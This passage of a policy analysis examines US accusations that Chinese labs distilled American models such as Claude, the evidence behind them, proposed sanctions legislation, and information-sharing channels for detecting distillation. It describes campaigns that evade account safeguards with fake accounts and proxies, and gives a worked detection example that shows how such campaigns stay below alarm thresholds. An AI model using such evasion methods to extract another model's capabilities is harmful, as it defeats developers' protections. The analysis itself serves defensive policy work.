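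The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. At least nine of the twelve came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could not have been used to train those first versions. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept both names. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, compares K2 with DeepSeek-V3-0324, the version of March 2025.

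| American model on the list | Release | Next DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
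| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. No OpenAI product has exactly those names.

Later versions therefore explain most of the list, but the dates are still wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies most likely made a drafting error and put evidence from a longer period under one heading. More important, the list contains very little evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The only listed models that were certainly available before R1's release are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither writes out long reasoning before it answers, so if DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from an American model, the agencies have not named that model.

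Moonshot's list has oddities too. It lists one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and as "Nano Banana", and it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets people train on its output. These oddities suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they don't make the central charge false, and the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

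The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, which is evidence that the answers were useful, but it doesn't show how good their models would have been without them.

### What a student can learn from answers

DeepSeek published one of the best experiments on this question in its R1 paper of January 2025. It trained two copies of a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The first went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and then solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The second was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and solved 72.6 per cent. For a model of this size, distillation worked better and needed far less computing.

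Sometimes a tiny set of examples is enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on the same competition from about 27 to 50 per cent. When they used all 59,000 of their examples, the score was only about three points higher. The model had presumably learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

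The same R1 paper also contains the best evidence that a strong developer can manage without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Web text written by OpenAI's models may have helped the base model, so R1-Zero is imperfect evidence, but copied reasoning can't explain most of that rise.

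Imitation also helps less as the student gets stronger. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that when a teacher model already exists, a student trained to imitate it outperforms one trained normally only up to a certain amount of computing, and that this limit rises with the student's size. Their students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the plain text a proxy account returns.

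Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a gain in training efficiency of about 2.5 times over K2 to two redesigned parts of the network, a scheme that activates 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks per word, and "refined training and data recipes". Moonshot could not have got the network design, or the software that trains it across thousands of chips, by asking Claude questions, because a model's answers reveal almost nothing about how its developer built it. The data recipes could include distilled data, but Moonshot gives no separate figure for their contribution.

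Skills that a student model learns from examples may also fail in unfamiliar settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tested models in timed games of the board game Risk. Despite its high benchmark scores, Kimi played about as well as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were roughly a year old. That would fit a model that had copied its teachers' benchmark skills. However, GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models, so a poor result in Risk is weak evidence of how a model was trained.

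### 32 billion tokens

The number of exchanges in Anthropic's February report sounds enormous, but it is small beside the text that goes into a model. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the three companies together collected text equal to about 0.2 per cent of that amount. This estimate assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange, but a long programming session can run to many times that. At the same length, the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would come to 380 billion tokens, or 2.6 per cent of V3's total.

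Distillers mostly use the answers after pretraining, however, so the exchanges should be compared with the data used at that later stage. DeepSeek trained V3 to follow instructions on about 1.5 million examples, less than a tenth of the number of February exchanges. This training took about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, also roughly 0.2 per cent, yet it made the model usable as an assistant. A small amount of data can therefore matter a great deal at this stage.

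Token counts can also understate how much Claude contributes to a student model's training. When Claude grades the student's attempt, it may return only a single number, but that number affects what the student learns from thousands of words it wrote itself. Many other exchanges add to the count but are worthless for training because they are duplicates, failures or ordinary customers' requests.

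The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the agencies' complaints, that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4's output, all 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, and DeepSeek's share in February was under 1 per cent of the exchanges, so including the purchase price would hardly change the total. DeepSeek may, however, have avoided the much larger expense of producing equally good examples itself. It had in any case said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

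### The modest view and Beijing's view

The two House committees agree with the agencies and write that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions on companies that use fraud to obtain American models' answers, but he thinks Washington exaggerates how much distillation helps. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents homegrown. He writes that stopping distillation "will slow, not stop" Chinese progress. SCSP is also alarmed by the distillation campaigns, but it accepts that benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from what it copied.

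The experiments favour Fedasiuk's view for the strongest Chinese developers. Distillation can save them a lot of time on skills such as reasoning and using tools, but they first need a good base model, which Moonshot and DeepSeek have shown they can build. A weaker company that trained on the same answers would probably gain more from them but still end up with a worse model.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said on 27 July that the accusations against Moonshot had no factual basis, because the Chinese and American models had come out so close together and some Chinese models already led in certain abilities. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, a spokesperson called distillation "a neutral technical approach" that developers use around the world, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies,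 according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the ministry's July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and noted that it both denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that everybody distils. The two positions are compatible, but the ministry would not need the second if it were confident of the first. The point about release dates helps only against the claim about Fable, since older Claude models had been out for months.

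The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models' output. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot offers for others to build on, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. The American complaint is about how Chinese companies obtained the answers, so it does not depend on how much those answers improved K3.

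### Evidence that would settle it

Moonshot holds the best evidence on the narrower question of whether K3 needed Fable. Developers save copies of a model throughout training. If Moonshot gave an independent laboratory a copy from before 9 June 2026, with records establishing its date, the laboratory could run the same benchmarks on it and on the released K3. Similar scores would show that K3 did not need Fable. Much higher scores for the released K3 would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the last weeks of training normally bring large gains anyway.

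Anthropic could estimate the contribution by experiment instead of inferring it from traffic. It has at least some of the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, and anyone can download the base model of Kimi K2. Anthropic could train one copy of that model on the exchanges and another on the same number of examples from open-weight models, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference in their performance would indicate roughly how much Claude's answers added, although the experiment would not reproduce K3 exactly.

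The new defences provide a rougher test of how much distillation contributes. In April Kratsios wrote that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, and Anthropic has cut the data distillers collect by 90 per cent or more, Chinese models should start to fall behind in the skills their developers took from Claude, especially long programming tasks. That may not happen soon, because the companies still have the answers they collected before the autumn and can turn to other American models, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

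## Sanctions on companies that copy models: the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The White House announced no penalty when it accused Moonshot in July 2026 of building Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. A bill that would make penalties more likely was already before Congress. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced it in April, calling such copying "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, would require the government to investigate distillation campaigns and name the companies behind them. Officials would then decide whether to add those companies to the Entity List, which restricts what they can receive from the United States, or to freeze their property.

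### From assessment to sanctions

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the steps would be:

1. By 29 June 2027 (180 days), the Commerce Department and the other agencies that decide on export licences determine which foreign companies have run campaigns against closed American models, and which sell access through fraudulent accounts. They also look for help from foreign governments, count the attempts of the previous two years and assess the damage.
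2. By 29 July (210 days), Commerce sends Congress an unclassified report, if necessary with a classified annex. It updates the report every year for three years.
3. Commerce publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who ran or directed a campaign in the past year. As worded, the list leaves out the account sellers, whom only the report to Congress has to identify.
4. Also by 29 July, the committee that manages the Entity List votes on whether to add the companies, along with any affiliate in which they own 50 per cent or more.
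5. The president may impose blocking sanctions on any company that the assessments identify, but does not have to.

The bill would also set up a confidential channel through which AI companies could report campaigns.

The compulsory vote covers only campaigns that take place after officials complete the first assessment. If they finish on day 180 and vote on day 210, they have to consider only those thirty days of activity, and nothing that Alibaba or Moonshot did in 2026. Huizenga may have meant to give companies a last chance to stop, but the limit looks more like a drafting error. BIS could still list earlier offenders under its existing powers, and the provision on blocking sanctions has no such cut-off.

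The president doesn't need the bill to impose sanctions either. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already allows them, and an existing order on hacking might cover distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The bill would add a duty to investigate by a fixed date and report the findings. Just Security considers this useful because the public record doesn't show how much any particular lab depends on distillation. However, the bill doesn't directly require investigators to determine this, and AI companies could choose whether to help them.

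### What counts as an attack

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also involve getting around access controls or geographic limits, using false credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid training on the answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the number of queries, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and how well the timing fits the development of another model.

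A company can commit an attack under the bill without deceiving anyone. Suppose a Canadian start-up opens an account in its own name, pays the full price, and trains a customer-service model on 5,000 answers, although the terms of service forbid it. This is an attack under the bill, which treats any foreign attacker as an "entity of concern", so the president could freeze the start-up's American assets. An American start-up that did the same would risk only a contract dispute.

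No president is likely to use the power this way, but critics object to basing federal sanctions on private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction for sanctions. This would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, most of which used false accounts, but not the Canadian start-up.

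The critics also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because officials might otherwise repeat what AI companies tell them. The request seems modest, given that the agencies' September advisory contained impossible dates.

The definition of an account seller is also broad, covering any foreign business that knowingly provides accounts to get around location limits, even if its customers only want help with homework. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people in China can reach the open internet.

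### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 after its session of 22 April 2026, IAPS reports. An amendment moved responsibility for the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the defence authorisation act, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added the bill as a separate Division E. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its defence bill.

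The text that House leaders prepared on 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions. None is named after Huizenga's bill, and Division E now covers the State Department. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists three export control measures in the text: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. In July, the same three were expected to be in the Senate's version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

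Huizenga's bill is on neither list. It could still be in the final division, "Other Matters", but its sponsors have probably failed to get it in. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days. If Huizenga's bill isn't part of it and doesn't pass separately by 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower bipartisan bill from October that would have the government write guidance on defending against distillation.

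### Three instruments compared

The third instrument, besides the Entity List and blocking sanctions, is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the president to report to Congress each year on foreigners who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company in the report, but may waive them if doing so is in the national interest.

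| What the lab would lose | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips and other controlled items | Needs a licence, usually refused | Yes | If the president chooses an export ban or blocking |
| Rented computing from US companies | Mostly no | Yes | If the president chooses blocking |
| Payments from American customers | No | Yes | If the president chooses blocking or a ban on bank transfers |
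| American investment | No | Yes | If the president chooses an investment ban or blocking |
| Property in the United States | No | Frozen | Frozen if the president chooses blocking |

None of the three would do much to stop the queries themselves. Anthropic already refuses to serve these companies, and a proxy service that ignores its terms of service would probably ignore a sanctions list too. Blocking sanctions would at least let prosecutors charge an American who knowingly helped.

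The 2022 act is the hardest to apply. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A developer sells its model's answers to millions of people, so an ordinary answer is hardly a secret. Claude's encrypted hidden reasoning is a better candidate. The law also counts misrepresentation as an "improper means" of learning a secret, but it allows reverse engineering. A distiller that uses false accounts arguably does both. IAPS wants Congress to declare this trade secret theft, which would settle the question and make sanctions under the act possible.

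### The rule on affiliates

For most of its history, the Entity List applied only to the organisations it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and suppliers could sell to it until BIS noticed. Just Security notes that the risk intelligence company Kharon has documented Chinese technology companies doing this within weeks of being listed.

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Singapore venture and another owned 25 per cent, the rule would cover the venture because their combined share is 55 per cent. The US suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since 10 November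 2026.

Even when in force, the rule extends a listing to a company's subsidiaries but not to its owners. If BIS listed DeepSeek, it would have to separately list DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. Huizenga's bill uses the same 50 per cent threshold but would have the committee vote on affiliates, so under the bill alone a new subsidiary could buy until the next vote.

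### The companies already on the list

The United States is not known to have put any company on the Entity List, or blocked its assets, for distillation. Hansen (2026) was still urging it to use the Entity List for this on 15 November 2026, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. But BIS has listed several Chinese AI companies for other reasons. It added SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii and others in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation.

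Zhipu's record since then weakens the case for putting companies on the Entity List. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled Claude that summer, and Zhipu has reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime in its September report.

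These cases don't prove that listing is useless. When BIS listed Zhipu, every company in China already needed a licence for advanced chips, so the listing added little. Listing matters more now that unlisted companies can get individual review of their licence applications for H200s. DeepSeek and Moonshot would lose that review if BIS listed them, although Beijing's import permits have been the tighter limit.

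### Do private defences already cost distillers enough?

The argument for sanctions begins with how little a company loses when it is caught copying a model. A company that loses its accounts buys new ones and faces no serious threat of a fine or lawsuit. Just Security calls this a combination of high expected benefit and "near-zero expected cost".

That was a fair description in the spring of 2026. If Anthropic's newer defences work as well as it reported in October, distilling Claude now costs much more per useful answer, even without sanctions. But a distiller can switch to a less protected model, as Zhipu did, whereas a government penalty would apply whichever American model it copied.

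### How much would a designation hurt?

Supporters also need a company to lose more from being designated than it gained by copying. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, organised a coalition letter in June that asked for penalties which "make such attacks cost more than they yield". Whether a designation would achieve this depends on the company.

DeepSeek has little exposure to blocking sanctions because High-Flyer finances it, it publishes its weights, and it has no known significant American business or property. MiniMax is far more exposed. It earned over 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, and blocking sanctions could remove it from app stores and payment systems. Alibaba is the most exposed because its shares trade in New York. The heaviest penalty would therefore fall on the company that ran by far the largest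 campaign in Anthropic's September report. But blocking Alibaba would also trap American shareholders' money, which makes it the least likely target.

Just Security proposes threatening sanctions against cloud companies in third countries that keep serving a blocked lab. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that needs Nvidia's chips and dollar loans would probably drop DeepSeek rather than risk sanctions. The threat could hurt a lab with no American ties of its own, but Washington would have to direct it at companies in friendly countries.

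### American users and cloud companies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. One prominent user, the coding company Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it accessed through the American hosting company Fireworks AI.

An Entity List entry for Moonshot would not stop such a company from using a published model, but blocking sanctions might. Cursor could no longer pay Moonshot. Even a user who paid nothing would rely on a copyright licence from Moonshot, and relying on it might count as a forbidden dealing in the blocked company's property. The user would have a defence, because IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020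 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, but nobody has tested whether it covers model weights.

Cloud companies would have to check whether any customer was a listed lab, an affiliate or a front, and industry groups have already complained about this burden. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues more broadly that export controls raise costs for American companies while their targets work through subsidiaries and intermediaries. The government could soften the effect with a general licence, a published permission that applies to everyone. For example, the Treasury could let Americans keep using weights they downloaded before a certain date but forbid new payments. This would protect existing users but leave the lab's influence in the United States mostly intact.

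IAPS notes that the bill would not stop federal agencies from using models made by companies on the attackers list, and proposes banning such use, with exceptions for research and national security. The ban would do little financial damage to those companies, but it would stop the government from buying models it calls stolen.

### Would a threat change behaviour?

In the simplest model of deterrence, a lab stops copying when

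*p* × *C* > *B*,

where *p* is the probability that Washington acts, *C* is what the penalty would cost the lab, and *B* is what the lab gains from copying. For a company with few American ties *C* is small. For Zhipu, the threat of an Entity List entry adds nothing to *C* at all, because it already has one. The dispute over Kimi K3 was largely about *B*.

The spring of 2026 offered a rough test of *p*. On 22 April the committee took up the bill, which it approved with no votes against. The next day the White House said it would seek ways to hold distillers accountable, and on 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Yet the two largest campaigns in Anthropic's September report, by Alibaba and Moonshot, ran from May to July. The more likely explanation is that the companies didn't believe sanctions were coming, but they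 may have hurried to collect what they could before sanctions came.

A Just Security article defends the word "may" in the bill, which makes sanctions optional. A president who has this choice can delay sanctions, offer to drop them if a lab shuts down its fake accounts, or combine them with other demands. If the law required sanctions as soon as officials identified a company, a lab they had already identified would gain nothing by stopping. The article proposes escalating in phases, with published conditions for reversing each one. The first phase would be the Entity List. The second would ban American cloud companies from supplying computing power for training, and would sanction individual executives and proxy operators. Full blocking sanctions would come last.

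Taking a company off the Entity List would be harder than this plan suggests. Under BIS's rules, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it, so a single department can keep a reformed company on the list. Officials would also have trouble verifying that a company had stopped copying models, since the copying depends on hiding who is behind an account.

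The case for mandatory sanctions rests on Washington's history of repeatedly complaining about Chinese theft of intellectual property and then doing little, a history that Just Security concedes is "a fair warning". If sanctions are optional, a president can trade them away for soybean purchases. The 2022 act is a compromise that makes sanctions compulsory but lets the president waive them. In practice, that compromise has mattered little for China. The government first used the act in February 2026, more than three years after it became law, against a Russian dealer in stolen hacking tools.

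### The trade truce

Trade negotiations can quickly lead a government to suspend an export control, as happened with the affiliates rule. Ten days after BIS issued the rule, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and hard drives. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff in reply. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and the US then suspended the affiliates rule for a year, while China did the same with its new rare earth controls.

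Washington has been careful with sanctions since. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a huge hack of American telephone companies, because it did not want to upset the truce. The committee approved Huizenga's bill about three weeks before Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, where IAPS expected export controls to be discussed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but none are known to have followed, though no official has said that the talks delayed action against the labs. Moonshot had good reason to doubt that it would be punished for using fake accounts, since the government had reportedly decided not to sanction a spy agency for hacking American telephone networks.

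### How China could retaliate

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the distillation charges without describing them. It has several laws to choose from.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the Chinese assets of people and organisations that help make or carry out foreign sanctions, refuse them visas and ban business with them. It also lets a Chinese company sue anyone who carries out such sanctions against it. An American cloud company with offices in Shanghai could face prosecution in the United States if it served a blocked lab and a lawsuit in China if it refused.

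China's commerce ministry can bar a foreign company from trading with or investing in the country by placing it on the Unreliable Entity List, which dates from 2020. The ministry added the American gene-sequencing company Illumina in February 2025 and banned it from selling its sequencers in China a month later. Listing Anthropic or OpenAI would accomplish little, since neither offers its models in mainland China. Beijing would instead have to punish companies uninvolved in the dispute.

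China could use its Export Control Law to retaliate. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and by May Ford had shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. The United States has almost no capacity to separate the heavier rare earths, according to research that Just Security cites, and building it will take years. Until then, Chinese retaliation for sanctions on an AI lab may hurt American carmakers.

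## Intelligence sharing between the US government and AI companies

Beijing has little reason to retaliate when American companies and agencies warn each other about distillation, because the warnings don't cut any Chinese company off from a market or a bank account. Warnings can also work faster than sanctions, since an AI company that learns which user accounts belong to a distiller can close them the same day.

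No single organisation sees a whole campaign. Anthropic knows which accounts query Claude, what they ask and which payment cards they use, but it can't see the same customer's accounts at OpenAI or Google. An intelligence agency may know which front company rents servers for a lab in Hangzhou, but it normally can't see the queries those servers send.

### Three companies, one campaign

Suppose three AI companies each count the new accounts per week that are paid for with cards from one particular bank and used almost only to ask about one narrow skill, such as repairing database software. Each company normally gets about 100, and the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. To limit false alarms, each company investigates only when the count reaches 130, three standard deviations above normal.

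A distiller opens 60 accounts, 20 with each company. This raises each company's count to 120, which is high but below the level that triggers an alarm. A count that high occurs by chance about one week in 44, so a company that watches hundreds of combinations of banks and skills will see several every week.

If the companies add up their counts, the normal total is 300, with a standard deviation of √300 ≈ 17.3, so the alarm sounds at 352. The actual total is 360, and a total that high would happen by chance only about once in 3,700 weeks. The companies investigate and find the campaign.

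Adding up the companies' account counts helps only moderately. Together, *n* companies can detect a campaign of 30/√*n* accounts at each company, instead of 30. For three companies, that is about 17. Comparing account details can help much more. If the distiller used the same 20 cards everywhere, each company would see 20 accounts with 20 different cards and nothing to connect them. Together, the companies would see that each of the 20 cards had been used to open an account at all three in the same week, for the same purpose. Some honest customers use one card for three services, but 20 of them are unlikely to do so in the same week and for the same purpose.

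The companies would still not know who was behind the accounts. If an agency could tell them that one of the network addresses belongs to a front for a Chinese lab, they could search for that lab's other accounts, and the government would have evidence for an Entity List case.

### What companies and agencies share now

AI companies share intelligence with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The update gives no numbers and doesn't mention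 distillation.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. According to Just Security, Bloomberg also found that the companies were sharing little information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

The government made its own commitments on 23 April 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four: to tell American AI companies which actors are running distillation campaigns and what tactics they use, to help the companies coordinate their defences, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The office named no distiller,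 and it conceded that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026).

A 2024 memorandum by President Biden told agencies to give AI developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information", according to GovCIO's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. In June 2026 the White House replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, which gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until about October, to form partnerships with willing companies. Agencies may offer these companies threat reports, joint exercises in attacking models, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

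The most visible product of this sharing so far is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026. A published advisory reaches developers of every size in every country, but it also reaches the distillers, which is a good reason to leave out details such as account identifiers. The advisory lists distilled models from several American developers, which suggests that companies have been giving the agencies information, though the agencies may also have learned of the distillation from their own intelligence.

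Little public evidence shows that sharing has stopped a campaign. Alibaba and Moonshot ran their largest known campaigns against Claude from May to July, after the Forum exchange and NSTM-4 had begun. Anthropic credits its own safeguards for the drop in harvested data that it reported in October. When Zhipu switched to another American company's model, a warning from Anthropic could have helped that company. The campaigns might have been larger without sharing, but no published data show how many accounts companies have closed because of tips from competitors or agencies.

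### The proposed channels

Section 4(f) of Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a channel for owners of closed models to report distillation campaigns and sellers of fraudulent accounts to the Commerce Department "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". The version of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April sets no time limit and doesn't require Commerce to warn anyone else. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice. Commerce would need a company's consent to reveal that company's confidential information in its public list of attackers or in the best-practices guide it would have to publish within 210 days.

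IAPS has proposed two amendments on sharing. One would let agencies share these reports confidentially with each other, so that officials deciding on sanctions could use them. The other would expand the assessment the bill already requires to cover legal barriers to sharing, including antitrust and privacy law. The second amendment is cautious, because the assessment would take up to 180 days and Congress would then have to pass another law to remove any barriers identified.

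The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee investigated Chinese open-weight models and made 12 recommendations in their report of 20 November, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One group of recommendations, headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", is separate from the measures to punish distillers. The 12 include an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product. Customers could use it to check whether a warning about a particular Chinese model applies to them.

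The government has also planned a permanent information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, like those through which companies in many industries exchange warnings. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Cyber Director's office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" but knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre has apparently not opened since.

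The delay wasn't inevitable. In July 2026 the White House announced a group, ordered by Trump in June, in which AI developers and essential services would share software flaws found by advanced AI (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Companies that want to report threats to AI systems can follow the voluntary procedures in a playbook that CISA (2025) published before the ISAC was planned.

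| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Speed | Protection for companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members send one another threats and flaws | No published time limit | Confidentiality and antitrust safeguards in the Forum's own rules | In use |
| NSTM-4 | Agencies tell AI companies about actors and tactics | No stated time limit | None of its own | In force |
| Section 4(f) | Owners of closed models report campaigns to Commerce | "Quickly" | Confidentiality, but no antitrust or liability shield | Bill |
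| IAPS amendment to 4(f) | Agencies pass those reports to one another | Not specified | Confidential handling | Proposal |
| AI-ISAC | Companies and agencies exchange AI security threats | Undecided | Undecided | Planned |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Developers share threats and help one another | After written notice to the Justice Department | Defence against antitrust claims | Bill |

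Any of these channels would work better with a common definition of distillation, because companies otherwise have to guess what to report. The bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026 would give the job of defining it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Johnson, NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary exchange between open models before writing its voluntary standards.

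### Antitrust doubt

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits (the "rule of reason"), but they treat price-fixing and some boycotts as automatically illegal. If OpenAI tells Google that a network address belongs to a distiller, a court would probably find no harm to competition. The risk is greater if the two agree to refuse the same customer, or if their reports reveal how much each sells and to whom. Just Security expects narrow security sharing to survive the rule of reason. However, lawyers would have to analyse each case, and a cautious legal department will slow the sharing.

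Companies had the same worry about sharing cybersecurity information, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded with a joint policy statement. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans, and concluded that antitrust was not and should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security author works, has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The agencies could issue one without Congress, but a later administration could withdraw it. It also would not bind the courts, so a banned customer could still sue.

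A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would go further. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes an "affirmative defense" for developers that work together in good faith on threats such as the theft or distillation of American models. This is weaker than an exemption, because a company that was sued would have to go through at least part of the lawsuit and prove that its conduct qualified before it could escape liability. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal.

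The bill would also require companies to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. This is a small burden if one notice can cover a standing programme, but if companies need a new notice for every campaign, the proxy services will have replaced their accounts before the companies can act. Google and the Law Reform Institute support the bill.

### The 2015 act and its deadlines

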